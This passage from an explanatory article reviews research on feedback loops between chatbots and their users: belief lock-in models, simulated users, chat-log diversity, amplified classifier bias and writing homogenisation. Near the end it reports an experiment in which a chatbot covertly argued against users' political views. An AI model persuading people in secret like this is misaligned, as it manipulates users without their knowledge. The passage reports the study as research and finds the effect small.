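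With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4. If new measurements arrive once per trip, then after five trips the first round of measurements has 1,365 times as much weight in a user's belief as the newest round, and about 75% of the total weight.

However, "false" here only means not exactly right. The group in this example mostly keeps the average of its first 100 measurements. If one measurement is typically off by 10 units, that average is typically off by about 1, so the group ends up closer to the truth than most of its members started, though far too confident. The outcome would be much worse if the early users shared a misconception, because averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone makes. The mathematical model rules this out by assuming that errors are independent.

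The condition may also be harder to meet than it looks. With a million users, tiny weights would be enough, but Qiu and colleagues respond that people give each opinion less weight as the group grows. They note that a poll of five million may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. The same could be true of the language model. If it averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the number of users would cancel out. Lock-in would then require users to take the model's answer at more than face value. Fact-checking and knowledge that the model gets from sources other than people also work against lock-in, and the researchers leave open whether these effects are strong enough to prevent it.

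### Simulated users who defer to an authority

For the simulations, the researchers used OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 Nano to play 100 people and an "authority" that those people consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One was whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority received everyone's beliefs and stated its own. Each simulated person then updated their belief, and GPT-4.1 rated it on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

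On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. In the run on whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, the group started in two camps, with an average belief near 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost everyone was at about 0.9.

The instructions made this outcome likely. They described the authority as having expertise and the simulated people as keen to update their beliefs. The authority had to choose one of the group's existing beliefs, so it could not report that opinion was divided. The simulated people had to take an "unambiguous" stance in fewer than ten words, with explicit instructions not to call the issue complex. No new evidence arrived during the simulation, and one model played every part, so any leaning it had would have pushed everyone the same way. The simulation shows that a group can converge when its members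 defer to a summary of their own opinions. It is weak evidence that real people would converge or end up at an extreme.

### Chat logs around new GPT versions

The third part of the study uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Qiu and colleagues started with about 838,000 conversations from one year and removed about 98,000 that looked like automated use. They reasoned that if the loop exists, the variety of users' messages should fall faster after OpenAI replaces a GPT version with one trained on newer human data.

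To measure variety, they had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup". They then arranged more than five million concepts in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. For two concepts picked at random from users' messages, the researchers found the smallest branch containing both. The diversity score is

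1 − log(average of tree size / branch size) / log(tree size)

In a tree of a million concepts, the score is 1 if the smallest branch containing both concepts in a pair is always the whole tree. It is 0.67 if that branch typically holds 1% of the tree's concepts, and 0 if all the concepts compared are identical.

This score is very sensitive to exact repetition. If one pair in 10,000 is the same concept twice and the rest are unrelated, the score is also 0.67. With two such pairs in 10,000, it falls to 0.62. A popular news story or a shared homework question could therefore lower it noticeably without affecting most conversations.

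Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results around version changes were more consistent. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downward at all three changes that had enough data, though some other measures gave a different result for the last one.

Qiu and colleagues don't give the size of the drop as a percentage. They also followed between 181 and 272 of the heaviest users, depending on the measure, and controlled for time, language and other factors. All six measures of diversity fell after version changes, but only two falls were statistically significant. Those two were small, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation per new version, judging by the variances in the regression.

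A change at the moment of a new release is better evidence than a gradual trend, because most other influences change smoothly. But besides having newer human data, a new version may be better at some tasks, refuse different requests or write in a different style, and any of these could affect what people ask. It could also attract different users to the site, or lead existing users to move some of their work from one model to another. GPT-4 data was also missing for four months. The researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A useful comparison would be an update that changed the model's abilities without adding new human data.

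Even a real drop in this score would not show that people's beliefs had become more alike, because the score counts which concepts people mention, not what they think about them. If one user asks for arguments for abortion rights and another asks for arguments against, their messages contain much the same concepts. Ten people who agree about everything but ask about ten different subjects would score as more diverse. The logs may therefore show that users' subjects narrowed slightly after new versions, but they provide very little evidence about lock-in.

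### A slight bias, exaggerated and passed on

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgments. On new sets of faces, it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. Another 50 people then did the task, first alone and then with the classifier. In each trial with the classifier, they answered before seeing its answer, so they could not copy it.

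| Who judged the faces | Share judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Classifier trained on their judgments | 65.3% |
| New group, before seeing the classifier's answers | 49.9% |
| New group, average while using the classifier | 56.3% |
| New group, last of six blocks with the classifier | 61.4% |

The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human judgments were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a bias of three percentage points added, it reproduced that bias exactly. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every set as sad. If a classifier can't find a pattern in the labels, its best guess is always the more common label. Pooling votes into one reward can turn a small majority into a near-certain answer in much the same way.

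The bias did not grow when people learned from other people. A group that had studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. People who then saw that group's answers did not become more biased. People changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the classifier but only 11% of disagreements with a person. The classifier was influential partly because its answers were more strongly biased and partly because people believed they came from an AI.

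In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points shifted their average error from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. But an accurate algorithm reduced their typical error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People underestimated how much the biased algorithm had affected them.

A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of its pictures showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. The rate did not rise among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

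Participants made quick perceptual and social judgments rather than talking with a chatbot. Someone who has half a second to judge 12 faces has little reason to resist a confident second opinion, but people often have reasons for their views on religion or taxes. Glickman and Sharot also ran the feedback loop only once. They did not train a new classifier on the more biased judgments, so it is unclear whether the bias would have kept growing. When people worked alone, their initial bias disappeared with practice.

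### One large loop or many small ones

The familiar comparison is with a recommender system, such as the software that picks videos for a feed. It learns what each person watches and shows them more of the same. In a filter bubble, one person sees mostly left-wing videos and another mostly right-wing ones, so each sees a narrower range and their views may move further apart. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and Qiu and colleagues cite both experiments that found these effects and studies that didn't.

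A chatbot writes its answers instead of choosing from other people's work, and a shared model learns from all its users together. If it gives left-wing and right-wing users the same account of a tax policy, their views may move closer together. The whole population could then come to share one error, with fewer people left who could notice it. A shared chatbot can still create something like a filter bubble if it agrees with whoever is asking.

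Giving each user a separate model would keep one group's mistakes from spreading to everyone, but it would replace the large loop with many one-person loops. The formula for lock-in implies that these small loops are harder to start. With one user and one model, the factor is just λ₁ × λ₂, so at least one side has to give the other's views more weight than face value. But if a small loop locks in, the error is likely to be larger, because it preserves one person's early evidence instead of the average of a hundred people's.

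Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out how these arrangements would affect writing style. In their mathematical model, each writer has a preferred style but moves partway towards the style of the language model they use. The table shows how much of the original difference between two writers remains if every writer moves halfway.

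| Which model people use | Difference that remains |
|---|---|
| One shared model that never changes | 50% |
| One shared model retrained on everyone's writing | 50% |
| Personal models, with two thirds of the new data from their own user | 75% |
| Personal models, with all new data from their own user | 100% |

Retraining the shared model changes the style that people converge towards but doesn't bring them closer together in the long run. Personal models preserve the differences between people, and in the last case each model ends up writing exactly as its user prefers. This is harmless when the preference is for long sentences. If the same thing happened with beliefs, people would still differ from each other, but each person's chatbot would only repeat what that person already thought.

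### New information and corrected errors

The main objection to the lock-in hypothesis is that models contain a lot of information their users don't have, so someone who asks about a conspiracy theory may get facts they have never seen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Together with the accurate algorithm in the dots experiment, this is good evidence that a model can correct mistakes instead of repeating them. But the same influence can spread errors just as well, so the benefit depends on the model having better evidence than its users and not just learning which answers they like.

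Velez and colleagues also tested how much a chatbot changes people's views in fairly ordinary use. They had 3,160 American voters use a chatbot they built for four weeks, then randomly assigned them to different versions for another eight. One version secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations.

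The secret arguments had so little effect partly because people rarely encountered them. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to that version never saw it mentioned. Even those who saw an argument moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

These results make rapid lock-in on political questions less likely, because the loop depends on people regularly adopting the model's views, but they don't rule it out. The chatbot argued against people's opinions, and people may be less resistant to answers that agree with them. Someone who asks directly about a subject also gets a full answer instead of a passing remark, which is closer to the open conversation that had the larger effect. And eight weeks is short compared with the years over which people and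 models could influence each other.

### Changes in people's writing

Studies of real writing cover longer periods, but they mostly measure style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 770,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. Texts in all three collections became more alike in complexity after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though the abstracts had already been moving that way. Increases in AI use predicted later falls in variety for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles.

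The same researchers had three models polish older texts written by people. This reduced the variation in complexity by 21% to 50% but preserved most of the meaning, so people's style can become more uniform while their ideas stay as different as before.

Style does not always become more uniform either. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, examined the full text of 14,262 long and short papers published between 1982 and 2026 at a large conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied in recent years. Papers began to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but the overlap returned to its historical level in 2026. The use of words that readers associate with AI peaked around 2024 and then fell, perhaps because authors learned to avoid them.

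*Who Thinks First?* (2026) measured content more directly, in an experiment on essays. People's essays were about equally varied whether or not the writers had used AI, with variety scores between 0.179 and 0.188 in all four conditions. Essays written entirely by AI scored only 0.065. But people who used a standard chatbot wrote essays closer in content to the AI's than the other participants did. A group's writing can thus move towards a model's without becoming less varied.

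None of these writing studies measured what people believe. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments, run either by companies on their own chatbots or by outside researchers with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. To test the full loop, researchers would also need to repeatedly retrain one group's model on that group's messages while another group used a model that never changed. They could survey people regularly to see whether opinions in the first group became more alike, and ask questions with known answers to see whether that group was becoming more accurate or just more certain.
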